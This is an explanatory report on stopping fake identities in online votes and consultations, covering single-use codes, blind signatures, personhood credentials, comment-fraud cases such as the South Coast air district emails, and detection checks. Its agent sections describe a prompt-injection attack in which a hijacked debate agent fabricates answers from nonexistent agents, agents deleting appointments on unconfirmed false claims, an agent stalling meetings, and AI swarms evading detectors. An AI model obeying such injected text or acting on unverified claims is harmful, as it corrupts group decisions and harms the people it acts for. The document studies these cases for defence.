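With single-use links, the organiser fixes the voter roll and generates a long random code for each person on it. Each person receives their code in a link sent to an address the organiser already had. When a ballot arrives, ordinary software looks up the code, accepts the ballot if the code hasn't been used, and marks the code as used. The agent reads only accepted ballots. Someone who claims to speak for a whole department still has only one code, so the software accepts only one ballot from them.

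The software should mark a code as used when the voter submits the ballot, not when the link opens, because some email security filters open links automatically. A voter who loses a link can get a new one, as long as the organiser cancels the old one first.

Anyone who can read a voter's email can steal their voting link, and a voter can sell or forward it. A voter who finds their link already used will probably complain, but someone who never meant to vote won't notice, so the organiser can notify each person through a second channel, such as a text message, when their link is used. The person who keeps the roll can also cheat by adding names or using absentees' links. A second person should compare the roll with an independent record, such as the payroll, before voting opens.

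With organisational sign-in, voters log in with their work accounts and the software accepts one ballot per account. An employee may hesitate to sell a password that also opens their email and payslips, so accounts are harder to buy than voting links. But some employees have two accounts, some teams share one, and former staff may still have theirs, so the organiser has to match the accounts to the voter roll. A dishonest administrator may also be able to log in as anyone.

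When people vote in a chat, the agent should identify each voter by the account number that the chat software attaches to each message, because people can often change their display names and can type any name in the text.

### Identity checks for the open public

A government identity is the nearest thing to a roll that covers everyone. *Clear Human Web*, by the independent researcher Porcelli (2026), bases a design for anonymous access to websites on the European Union's digital identity wallet, an app that holds a state-issued credential with a person's identity data. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one such wallet for free by the end of 2026, and the credential has to be unique within its state.

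The wallets do not yet give a poll organiser an easy way to run an anonymous vote. To ask for the credential, an organisation must register under rules that apply from 24 December 2026. A website can also recognise a credential that is presented to it again, and two websites can compare the credentials they received. Porcelli describes a better method, in which the wallet proves that it holds a valid credential without showing it, but says it is not ready to deploy.

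The EU's age-verification system is closer to use. A provider checks a person's age and issues a batch of single-use attestations, which websites can accept without registering. In April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make the system available by the end of the year. But the system would not limit people to one vote, because an adult could use each attestation in a batch to cast a separate ballot.

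Checking people's documents directly can reveal far more about them than a poll needs. According to a study Porcelli cites, one company serves more than 60% of the websites that verify age in US states that require age checks. The company often asks for a photo of the person's face, a government document and the name of the website they want to visit.

*Proof of personhood* shows that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the same system, without necessarily revealing who the person is. World, the project behind World ID, does this by scanning people's irises with its own device and says it has verified about 18 million people. The poll receives a cryptographic proof instead of the scan. Voters have to trust World with their enrolment, and the poll's organizers have to trust it not to register people who don't exist.

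Another approach is to have everyone attend at the same time, because nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in person and each receives one credential. An online system called Idena instead gave everyone a test at the same moment. This comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because the number of tests a person can take at once varies much less than the number a computer can take. But Porcelli reports that Idena users rented out their keys to people who then controlled many accounts. The test showed that a different person had earned each key, but not whether that person was still using it.

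In 2024 Adler and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials* as a general framework for such systems. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, which that person can use without revealing their identity. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so if a poll accepts credentials from a government, an iris-scanning company and a bank, one person may be able to vote three times without breaking any issuer's rules. Porcelli describes the proposal as a concept that nobody has deployed.

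### How to vote once without being named

The cryptographer David Chaum invented the *blind signature* for digital payments. It lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it, so the check on a voter's identity can be kept separate from the ballot. A vote could work as follows.

1. The voter's device picks a long random serial number.
2. The device disguises it by combining it with a second random number.
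3. The voter proves their identity to the issuer and sends the disguised number.
4. The issuer checks that the voter is eligible and has not had a token before, signs the disguised number, and ticks the voter off.
5. The device removes the disguise. It now has a valid signature on a serial number that the issuer has never seen. The number and its signature together are the token.
6. The voter submits the token with the ballot. The counting software checks the signature, rejects the ballot if it has already seen that serial number, and otherwise records the vote.

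In the version based on RSA, a widely used form of encryption, all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large public number n. The issuer also has a public exponent e and a secret exponent d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number. If m is the serial number and r the disguise, the device sends m × rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, the signature on m. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which should give m.

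A toy example uses n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The voter picks the serial number 5 and the disguise 2. The device computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7, to the issuer. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and gets a remainder of 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. The poll checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, which matches the serial number. The issuer sees only 7 and 28, and the poll sees only 5 and 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also sign a scrambled form of the serial number, so that nobody can invent a signature and work backwards to a serial number that fits.

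The mathematics hides the link between voter and ballot, but other information can reveal it. If only one person collects a token at 10:02 and a ballot arrives at 10:03, the voter is easy to guess. Issuing all the tokens before voting opens reduces this risk. A voter's network address can also identify them, as can what they write if the ballot allows free text. Porcelli adds that a malicious issuer can trace people through the values it signs in a batch.

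Anonymity also makes some kinds of cheating harder to trace. A voter can sell a token as easily as a link. A corrupt issuer can sign extra tokens for itself, and nobody can later tell which ballots were cast with them. The issuer should publish how many tokens it has signed, and an observer should compare this with the number of people the issuer has ticked off and the number of ballots. If the observer finds 12 extra ballots, they can't overturn a margin of 40, but with a margin of 8 the organiser may have to repeat the vote.

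In Porcelli's design for the web, one registered issuer checks the wallet and gives each person a limited number of tokens, and each website can check only that a token is valid. Until wallets allow each person only one pseudonym at the issuer, someone could exceed the limit by returning under another pseudonym. The tokens also carry no personal details, so a city could not use them to check that a voter lives there.

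With World ID, the voter's device combines a secret with the name of the poll to produce a code. It also proves that the secret belongs to an enrolled person, without revealing the secret. The device produces the same code each time the person votes in the same poll, so the software can reject a second ballot. The code is different in every poll, so nobody can use it to connect the person's votes across polls.

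### Vouching through social ties

SybilGuard and its successors, SybilLimit and SybilInfer, replace the central issuer with a network in which people vouch for those they trust. An attacker can create a thousand accounts that vouch for one another, but must fool or pay a real person for each link to the honest users. The false accounts therefore form a cluster with few links to everyone else. The software follows chains of links through the network to estimate which accounts belong to that cluster.

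This method limits the number of sybils only if honest people are well connected to each other and reluctant to vouch for strangers. On a social network where people accept requests from anyone, an attacker can easily build links. The method can also mistake a small, close-knit group of real people, such as recent immigrants who mostly know one another, for a cluster of sybils. That is a serious drawback in a public poll because their views may differ from everyone else's.

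### Why false identities get cheaper in bulk

The attack-cost formula given earlier multiplies the number of votes by the price of an identity. That price often falls when someone buys many identities, because one phone number or network address can support several. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect on attack cost, using prices that Thomas and colleagues published in 2014 for phone-verified Google accounts.

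An attacker could buy a verification code for 14 cents, which was good for one account. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents, and the researchers assumed that it could verify five accounts, because phone numbers shared by five or more accounts held 58% of the abusive accounts. Each account also needed an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which together cost 0.57 cents. When every card is fully used,

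cost per account = price of card ÷ accounts per card + other costs per account

This brings the cost per account to between 3.4 and 9 cents, compared with 14.6 cents for an account with its own code. An organiser who assumed one code per account would overestimate the cost of an attack by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The 41 false votes in the 520 to 480 example would cost between $1.49 and $3.73 instead of $5.97.

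The researchers calculated these costs and did not measure any attacks. The cheapest phone-verified accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than the cost of an account with its own code. This fits the researchers' explanation, but free internet phone numbers could also explain the low price. When the researchers used code prices from 2024–25 (26 cents in the US and 10 cents in the UK) but kept the old SIM prices, the overestimate ranged from 1.2 to 4.3 times.

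Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better than making verification more expensive. If SIM cards cost 42 cents, a limit of three accounts per number removes an attacker's saving from using them instead of buying codes. If they cost 14 cents, the limit has to be one. Raising the price of a code by a cent would cost honest people a cent each without affecting attackers who use SIM cards. A poll should accept one vote per phone number and give people who share a phone another way to vote.

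Network addresses have the same weakness. Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, limits how many of its relay servers can run from one address, and in 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that the change cut the cost of running a quarter of the relays in one important role by 8% to 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a relay. A poll could also limit the number of votes from each address, but a strict limit would block colleagues who share an office connection.

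Identities also get cheaper when an attacker can reuse them. In an online community that votes every month, someone who buys 50 accounts for the first vote can use them in the next eleven for almost nothing. Asking voters to verify themselves again for each vote raises the attacker's cost.

A community can avoid sybils by weighting votes by stake, the money or digital currency each member locks up. An attacker who splits a stake among a hundred accounts gains no voting power. But this method measures wealth instead of counting people, and the attacker gets the stake back. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the total cost of keeping the influence of s participants over T rounds. It proves that the cost grows more slowly than s × T when the resource can be divided, added up, reused and moved between identities, as stake and computer hardware can. The cost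 grows in proportion to s × T only if participants have to supply the resource anew each round and cannot save or transfer it.

These are mathematical results about idealised resources. Real systems are also heavily concentrated, but this could have other causes too. In 2023, for example, one service, Lido, controlled about 30% of the currency staked on Ethereum. A fee would have to be paid again for every vote, but it would exclude poorer people.

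### Puzzles that a person must solve in time

A CAPTCHA is meant to make an attacker spend human effort on every false vote, but Porcelli cites evidence that by 2010 an attacker could pay people as little as a dollar per thousand solutions. A later program passed every challenge in one version of Google's reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. Another study tested seven solving services and six AI agents and found such puzzles broadly ineffective.

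In *Human Challenge Oracle*, Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) propose having people repeatedly solve short challenges. Each challenge is tied to one identity and one period and expires within seconds, so nobody can solve challenges in advance or use one solution for two accounts. The researchers tested four kinds of challenge on 30 people, who each did 20 of each kind, and gave publicly available AI models 100 trials of each kind.

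| Challenge | People who succeeded | Average time for people | AI models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a distorted image | 92% | 6.2 seconds | 12% |
| Solve a short reasoning task | 85% | 11.8 seconds | 18% |
| Read a phrase aloud or make a movement | 100% | 8.1 seconds | about 0% |
| Follow or select moving targets | 95% | 14.5 seconds | about 0% |

The percentages are shares of attempts. The large gap is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. The researchers call their results illustrative. They do not name the models, and they used them through standard interfaces without adapting them to the task. Slow replies caused many of the failures. The models averaged 18.4 seconds on the images and 22.1 seconds on the reasoning tasks. A faster model or a program built for the purpose could do much better.

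Even if no machine could pass the challenges, a longer voting period would let one person vote more times. Someone who needs 15 seconds per challenge could cast about 240 votes in an hour. To limit each person to one vote, the poll would have to challenge everyone at the same moment, as Douceur's argument requires. An attacker could still hire people, many honest voters would miss the moment, and some would be unable to complete the challenge because of a disability.

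### When software agents vote

People increasingly let AI agents act for them, and some will ask an agent to vote. A puzzle that excludes every machine would also exclude these voters. Checking that each agent is a separate program would not stop an owner from voting many times, because the owner can start a thousand copies for almost nothing. The organiser should instead allow one vote for each *principal*, the person or organisation responsible for one or more agents.

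Chugh, Singh and colleagues propose in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) that every agent sign its messages, so that the recipient can check which agent sent them and that it acts for a known principal. They did not test this part of their design. In a vote, the agent would present its principal's single-use code or anonymous token. If two copies of an agent submit different choices with the same code, a rule announced beforehand determines whether the first or the last counts.

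A signature shows who is responsible for a message but not whether it is true. Chugh and colleagues had agents schedule meetings for a professor and a student, and falsely told one agent that the other side's existing appointment had been cancelled. In some runs the other agent deleted the appointment and booked the meeting, even after noting that nobody had confirmed the cancellation. Claudius also acted on unconfirmed claims, so a message claiming eleven votes should count as one vote even if it is signed.

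The researchers also had one agent stall a group meeting by replying promptly with excuses. The group often postponed the meeting because nobody had specified how many participants it needed to go ahead. The organiser of a vote among agents therefore has to set a deadline and a quorum (the minimum number of votes for a valid result) before voting starts.

Agents are easiest to tie to their principals inside one organisation, which already knows whom each agent works for. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, and list agent identity standards as a gap. Standards for agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers) are also at an early stage. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards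 written directly for AI agents were final. One of the drafts lets agents register themselves, which would not stop one owner from registering many agents.

### False agents that sway the others

False identities can also change the outcome by influencing genuine voters. In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) tested this on a system of four AI agents that answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Such debates can improve accuracy because an agent that made a mistake can learn from the others.

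The researchers used prompt injection to take over one of the four agents. The injected text told it to ignore the other agents and write several wrong solutions, each under the heading the system used to introduce a separate agent's answer. The other three agents then saw responses from two additional agents that did not exist, both agreeing on the wrong answer. The message also described the fake agents as highly confident and widely respected.

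The group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of maths problems, and from 86.67% to 46.67% on questions about logical fallacies. The attack still worked when the researchers took over one agent in six. Across two sets of maths problems, it caused wrong answers 56.66% of the time, compared with 6.67% for an older attack that tells an agent to repeat its last action.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of the false agents alone. The agent the researchers took over ran on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model than the one behind the other three, so the group also lost its best member. Without an attack, the mixed group did about 56% better at maths than four agents using the weaker model. When all the agents used the same model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, the attack reduced accuracy on logical fallacies only from 94% to 78%. The main results are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests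 that each set had as few as 15 questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models resisted the false answers better than the others.

Still, the attack shows that an agent should not count the names in a message to learn how many others agree. The software should label each message with its real sender and treat everything inside it as coming from that sender. Voting agents should also submit their choices before they see anyone else's. If the group needs to discuss the question, it can do that first and vote separately afterward, although false agents could still influence the discussion.

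### Choosing checks for a workplace and a city

Suppose a company of 300 people votes on a new shift pattern, and 40 of its warehouse workers have no company email. The organiser takes the voter roll from the payroll on a fixed date, and the staff representatives check it. An outside firm generates 300 single-use codes, sends 260 by email, and delivers 40 on paper in sealed envelopes that the workers sign for. The company sees the ballots without knowing who has which code, and the firm never sees the ballots, so the vote stays secret as long as the two do not share their records. If the staff do not trust them to keep their records separate, blind-signed tokens are worth the extra effort.

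Suppose 270 people vote, leaving 30 codes unused, and the new pattern wins by 140 to 130. An attacker could reverse the result by stealing 11 of the unused codes. The most likely attacker is therefore someone inside the firm who can see which codes are unused, not an outsider with false email addresses. Telling each person by text message or letter when their code has been used makes the theft hard to hide. An employee may let an AI assistant fill in the ballot, since the code still allows only one vote.

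Suppose a city of 200,000 wants to know whether residents support closing a street to cars. It posts an open poll that allows one vote per verified phone number. Of 5,000 votes, 2,600 are in favour and 2,400 against. An opponent would need 201 false votes to reverse the result, which would cost about $52 at 26 cents per verification code. Even a much larger margin would not cost much to overturn, so the phone check is too weak for a decision that many people care about.

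If the city has a register of residents, it should post each adult a letter with a single-use code. Stealing 201 letters from different homes is much harder than buying 201 phone codes, and letters also reach people without a smartphone. To save money, the city could send codes to only 3,000 residents chosen at random, which would give a better picture of public opinion than polling people who choose to take part. Using the electoral roll instead of the register would leave out residents who cannot vote in elections, so the city would have to decide whether their views should count.

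To avoid leaving anyone out, it is better for the city to keep one list of codes and offer several ways to collect a code than to accept several kinds of proof. If a letter, an identity wallet and a phone number were each accepted as proof, one resident could vote three times, and an attacker would choose the easiest one to exploit. A resident who loses the letter with their code could show an identity document at a library or use a wallet that reveals their name and address. Staff would cancel the old code before issuing a new one.

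If the city has no usable register, it can still run the open poll with the phone check, but only as an advisory poll. It can also let everyone comment without an identity check, provided it keeps the comments separate from the votes.

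## Checking the submissions received for fakes and stolen names

A city that lets anyone comment without an identity check has no voter roll to compare the names against. It can only examine the submissions after they arrive and ask some of the people named on them whether they wrote them. An air-pollution agency in California did both and still could not tell how many of the 20,000 emails it received were genuine.

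### The South Coast air district emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters, to encourage a switch to electric ones. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. This time it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, which it rejected by 7 votes to 5.

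The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns and advertises it as AI-powered. The campaign was run by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. Emails from 4% of them would account for the total, so the number alone does not show that anything was wrong.

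According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, other details made the agency's staff suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. The agency said that so few replies "did not allow us to draw a definitive conclusion" about the whole batch.

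Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI to write these letters, though he says other clients do use its AI tools. He suggested that the three people might have forgotten, and said confidentiality agreements kept him from explaining how the company produced the comments or found the senders. His denial about AI doesn't settle whether the letters are genuine, because that depends on whether the people named as senders approved them, regardless of who or what wrote them.

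It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the newspaper's story, also describes other pressures. The federal prosecutor for the region had threatened a court challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about costs. Klink says almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules.

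Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. (The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rules.) No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote. In April 2026, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), was still calling for one. The newspaper's late-August report on California's new law, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), mentions no investigation.

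Similar complaints came from other places. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business group used a platform called Speak4 to send air regulators dozens of emails, and ten of the people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written them. The group denied using AI. Ten denials among dozens of emails are stronger evidence than three among 20,000, because they make up a substantial part of the campaign even if every other email was genuine. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had helped to produce in support of a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

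### What five replies can show

Three denials in five replies suggest that 60% of the emails were false, but with so few replies, the true share could be almost anything. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Its lower end is the share of false emails at which three or more denials in five would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the share at which three or fewer would be equally rare.

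If that range holds for all 20,000 emails, between 3,000 and 19,000 of them would be false. Even in the worst case, about 1,000 people would have written to an agency that usually hears from a handful.

This calculation treats the five as a random draw from all the senders, but they were not, because 167 of the 172 people never replied. Someone who learns that an email was forged in their name has more reason to reply than someone who really sent one, so the five replies may overstate the share of false emails. They may also understate it, because an invented person cannot reply. If the five replies were accurate, we can be certain only that at least 3 of the 172 emails were false and at least 2 were genuine.

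The uncertainty was lost when others retold the story. A coalition of Californian cities and counties wrote to legislators that "many" people in the agency's check had been unaware of the messages, when the number was three. The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became California's new law. An organiser who publishes such a check should report the number of people contacted, the number of replies and the interval together.

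### How to check a sample of senders

To estimate the share of false submissions to within e either way, an organiser needs roughly this many replies:

replies needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the true share of false submissions. Nobody knows it beforehand, so the organiser uses 0.5, which gives the largest number of replies needed. An estimate within ten percentage points takes 97 replies, and one within five points takes 385. With 20,000 submissions, the total hardly affects these numbers.

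Only 2.9% of the people contacted in the South Coast case replied. At that rate, the agency would have had to write to about 3,340 people to get 97 replies, and to about 13,200 to get 385. The main problem is that those who reply may differ from those who don't, and writing to more people would not solve it.

Persistence works better. Compare two imaginary checks on the same batch:

| | One email to many people | Repeated contact with a few |
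|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 3,340 | 150 |
| Replies | 97 | 100 |
| Denials | 29 | 30 |
| Estimate from the replies | 30%, give or take 9 points | 30%, give or take 9 points |
| Possible share of false submissions among those contacted | 1% to 98% | 20% to 53% |

In the last row, the people who didn't answer are all counted as genuine in the lower figure and all counted as false in the upper one, so the range doesn't depend on any assumption about them. The second check involves a fraction of the people but is far more informative because two thirds of them answered. Getting that many answers may take an email, two phone calls and a letter for each person.

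A smaller check is enough if the organiser only wants to rule out a large problem. If 60 people chosen at random all confirm their submissions, the organiser can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the batch are false.

Clevinger's suggestion that people forget is reasonable, and an organiser can measure how often it happens. The method is to put the same question to people who certainly wrote, such as those who also spoke at the meeting. If a share m of these known senders deny writing, and a share d of the people in the suspect batch do, then

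share of false submissions = (d − m) ÷ (1 − m)

For example, if 10% of the known senders and 37% of the suspect batch deny writing, about 30% of the batch is false. The formula assumes that genuine senders in both groups are equally likely to forget writing and that everyone whose name was stolen denies writing. Known senders who attended a meeting may remember better than people who clicked a button, in which case the false share is lower than the formula gives.

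The details of the check matter too:

1. Choose the people with a random number generator, and sample each suspicious group separately from the rest. A result for one campaign's emails reveals nothing about another's.
2. Contact them within days, while they still remember.
3. Use a phone number or postal address from an independent source where possible. Whoever forged the letter may also have supplied the email address on it, and could reply "yes" from there.
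4. Show each person the exact text and ask whether they sent it or allowed someone to send it for them. Offer "not sure" as an answer.
5. Record people who cannot be found separately from people who do not reply.

Such questions may discourage people from commenting. Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected to the Californian bill partly because officials might interrogate members of the public about their comments. Oakland Privacy points out that people may use an alias when they comment at a local public meeting in California. The organiser should therefore explain that the check is random and that nobody has to answer.

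Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes planners who prefer lighter checks, such as asking each commenter for a ZIP code. This discourages few people from commenting and helps show where comments come from. It would not stop a campaign that already has a database of names and addresses, which would include ZIP codes.

### Finding copies of the same letter

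Contacting people is slow, so the organiser first has to decide which submissions to ask about. Software can find exact copies by removing differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters, then grouping the texts that match.

Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity. One common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of words. With runs of three words, "please reject this rule" becomes "please reject this" and "reject this rule". The similarity of two texts is the number of different runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. If two people send the same 200-word letter but one changes a single word in the middle, the letters share 195 of 201 different runs, so their similarity is 97%. In a ten-word message, the same change can reduce it to 45%, so using the same threshold for long letters and short comments works badly.

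Comparing every pair of 20,000 letters would take about 200 million comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of this work. It uses a fixed formula to turn each run of words in a letter into a number, and keeps the smallest. The chance that two letters have the same smallest number equals their similarity. Repeating this with, say, 200 formulas gives each letter a fingerprint of 200 numbers, and the share of numbers that match between two letters estimates their similarity. The software then compares in detail only the letters whose fingerprints partly match.

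*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash to group mass campaigns among 42.3 million comments on proposed US federal regulations. It did not use MinHash to remove fakes, and organisers should not do so either, because real supporters often send identical words, as in the honest campaigning described earlier. Copied text shows that submissions share a source, but not whether the people named on them exist or consented. A rule that discards copies would mostly silence people who lack the time or confidence to write their own letter.

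Grouping is still useful because a reader can deal with 5,000 identical letters by reading one, and the organiser can draw a separate sample of senders from each large group.

### Checking senders, timing and accounts

Four other checks use records about a submission instead of its text. Like copied text, a suspicious result on one of these checks can justify asking the sender about the submission, but it isn't enough by itself to justify rejecting it.

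| Check | Procedure | What it catches | Honest people it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and network records | Compare the name on each message with the address and server that sent it, and group messages by network address | One sender using many names | People who used a campaign's web form or share an office, library or home connection |
| Timing | Plot arrivals by the minute beside campaign mailings and news | A program that sends at regular intervals | People answering the same appeal at once |
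| Account age | Count the accounts created after the announcement | Accounts made for the purpose | People who joined in order to comment |
| Links between accounts | Connect accounts that share a phone number, device or recovery address | One person running many accounts | Families, and people who rely on a carer or a shared device |

The sending software fills in the name and address shown at the top of an email, so they can be false. The receiving mail server keeps a more reliable record of which server delivered the message, and can check whether the owner of the address has authorised that server. In the South Coast case, these records could show that CiviClick had delivered the messages, but not whether the people named had agreed, because a legitimate campaign platform also sends letters on its users' behalf.

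The platform itself should have better evidence, such as records of when each person pressed "send" and what text was on the screen. An organiser can announce before the consultation opens that anyone who submits letters in bulk must keep these records and hand them over for a random sample of senders. Under that rule, Clevinger could not have relied on confidentiality agreements, because his clients would have known the condition from the start. The platform could forge its records, so the organiser should still contact some senders directly.

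A sudden burst of submissions is also weak evidence. Klink said CiviClick carried out two rounds of outreach, so there would probably be two peaks even if every email was genuine. Perfectly regular gaps between submissions are more suspicious, but a program can easily add random delays. Attackers can also get around checks on account age by buying old accounts, or by creating new ones and waiting.

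Following long chains of links between accounts can lead to false accusations. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same office connection, Ben and his sister share a phone, and the sister uses a computer at the library. A program that treats each link as proof would put Ana in the same group as everyone at the library. To avoid this, the organiser can ignore anything that many unrelated people share and require at least two separate links between a pair of accounts before grouping them.

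### When every letter is different

Forgers who wanted to send thousands of letters used to either copy a template, which was quick but left obvious traces, or pay people to write different ones. A language model can write thousands of different letters for almost nothing, so different wording no longer shows that the senders wrote independently.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) defines a malicious *AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Most software for finding coordinated accounts looks for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, so agents that use different slang and post at different times would escape it.

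They propose that platforms continuously monitor for unusual coordination, without judging whether the content is true. They accept that attackers will adapt, for example by training agents to imitate a real grassroots campaign. Real campaigns also produce bursts of activity, so a detector may mistake them for attacks. They see the aim as making attacks more expensive and riskier, since no detector will stop them all.

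The article is an argument based on earlier research, not an experiment, and it presents the harms as conditional. It cites findings that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content that a Russian agency posted during its 2016 operation, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. These findings are a good reason to doubt that a swarm would easily change people's minds. They are less reassuring for a count, because a false submission affects the total once the agent includes it, even if it persuades nobody.

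Evidence published since then concerns systems in which people still take part. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes *cyborg propaganda*, in which an organiser issues an instruction, software writes a different message for each supporter in that supporter's own style, and the supporter posts it under their real name. The paper cites an investigation that found clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal for LogiVote, a product that generates unique comments for users to post. It also cites leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a system that profiles political targets and generates content about them.

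None of this shows that a fully autonomous swarm has flooded a public consultation, and in the Californian cases it is not even certain that anyone used AI to write the letters. But cyborg propaganda would pass all the checks described so far, including contact with the senders, who would truthfully confirm that they had sent the messages. A count of people should include these senders, since each is real and chose to take part, but an organiser would be wrong to treat their letters as thousands of people reaching the same conclusion independently.

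### Detectors of AI-written text

An organiser might try software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. When most submissions are human, many of those it flags can be human too, even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose people wrote 18,000 of 20,000 comments and a model wrote the rest. A detector that catches 90% of the AI texts and wrongly flags only 2% of the human ones would flag 1,800 AI texts and 360 human ones, so one in six flagged comments would be human-written. If only 200 of the 20,000 comments were AI-written, more than two thirds of those flagged would be human-written at the same rates.

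These errors may mainly affect particular groups. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors misclassified, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI text. Detectors and language models have both changed since, so an organiser would have to test a current detector on comments from its own public. Someone trying to evade the detector can also run each letter through it and keep only those that pass.

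Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show whether the named person approved it. It would also flag a submission from someone with dyslexia who dictated three points to ChatGPT and sent the result. Detectors are therefore a poor basis for excluding anyone. At most, an organiser could use one to choose which groups of submissions to sample more heavily.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

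The largest known case happened before language models could write convincing letters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications in the United States, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments it counted were fake.

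The fake comments came from both sides. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them. The firms they paid to recruit supporters instead put real people's names on comments without their consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

Contacting a sample of senders would have exposed the industry's fakes more clearly than the student's. Many of the people whose names the industry's contractors used could have been found and would have denied writing, whereas the student's invented supporters would not have answered. An organiser who ignored the missing replies would have concluded that only the industry was cheating. The organiser should therefore record people who cannot be found as a separate result.

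The FCC's reply shows that the totals did not have to matter much. Spangher and colleagues, who put the number of comments at 25 million, note that the agency, unusually, cited individual comments by ID number. An earlier researcher had used these citations to match about 1,200 comments with the agency's responses. The agency was answering particular arguments, and millions of copies of a letter added nothing to the argument in the first copy.

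### Why a consultation need not count heads

US agencies must invite comments on most proposed regulations. Courts expect agencies to respond to significant comments, but not to follow the majority. Spangher and colleagues estimate that when agencies add or modify part of a rule in connection with a comment, they adopt the commenter's wording in 11% to 26% of cases and put the substance in their own words in another 12% to 32%. Language models did most of the classifying, and people who checked samples of the labels agreed with about 95% of them. The exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a single well-informed comment can change a rule.

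The same study asked language models to comment on proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of their feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The models tended to criticise proposals in general terms, without the evidence, citations and personal experience that people supplied. Large numbers of AI-written letters may therefore add few new arguments, although a campaign that gives the model good evidence could produce better letters.

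As elected or appointed officials, the South Coast board's members may reasonably want to know how many residents object to a fee. But they could not have learned this even from 20,000 genuine emails, because the campaign approached people likely to oppose the rules. They would have needed to survey a random sample of residents.

The main US guidance is a 2021 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. It covers three kinds of comments, and a single comment can belong to all three. *Mass comments* arrive in large numbers, often with identical or nearly identical text. *Computer-generated comments* are written by software. *Falsely attributed comments* carry the names of people who did not submit them.

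For mass comments, the Conference recommends software that groups copies, and suggests that an agency could publish one example with the number received. It advises agencies to label comments identified as computer-generated or store them separately. It also recommends that people who find their names on comments they did not submit be able to ask the agency to remove the comment or make it anonymous. The recommendation is not binding. It predates ChatGPT, and its advice on grouping copies is less useful against letters that all differ.

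### California's new law

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1159 in August 2026 in response to the South Coast case. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The governor approved the bill on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Like most Californian laws, it will probably take effect on the following 1 January.

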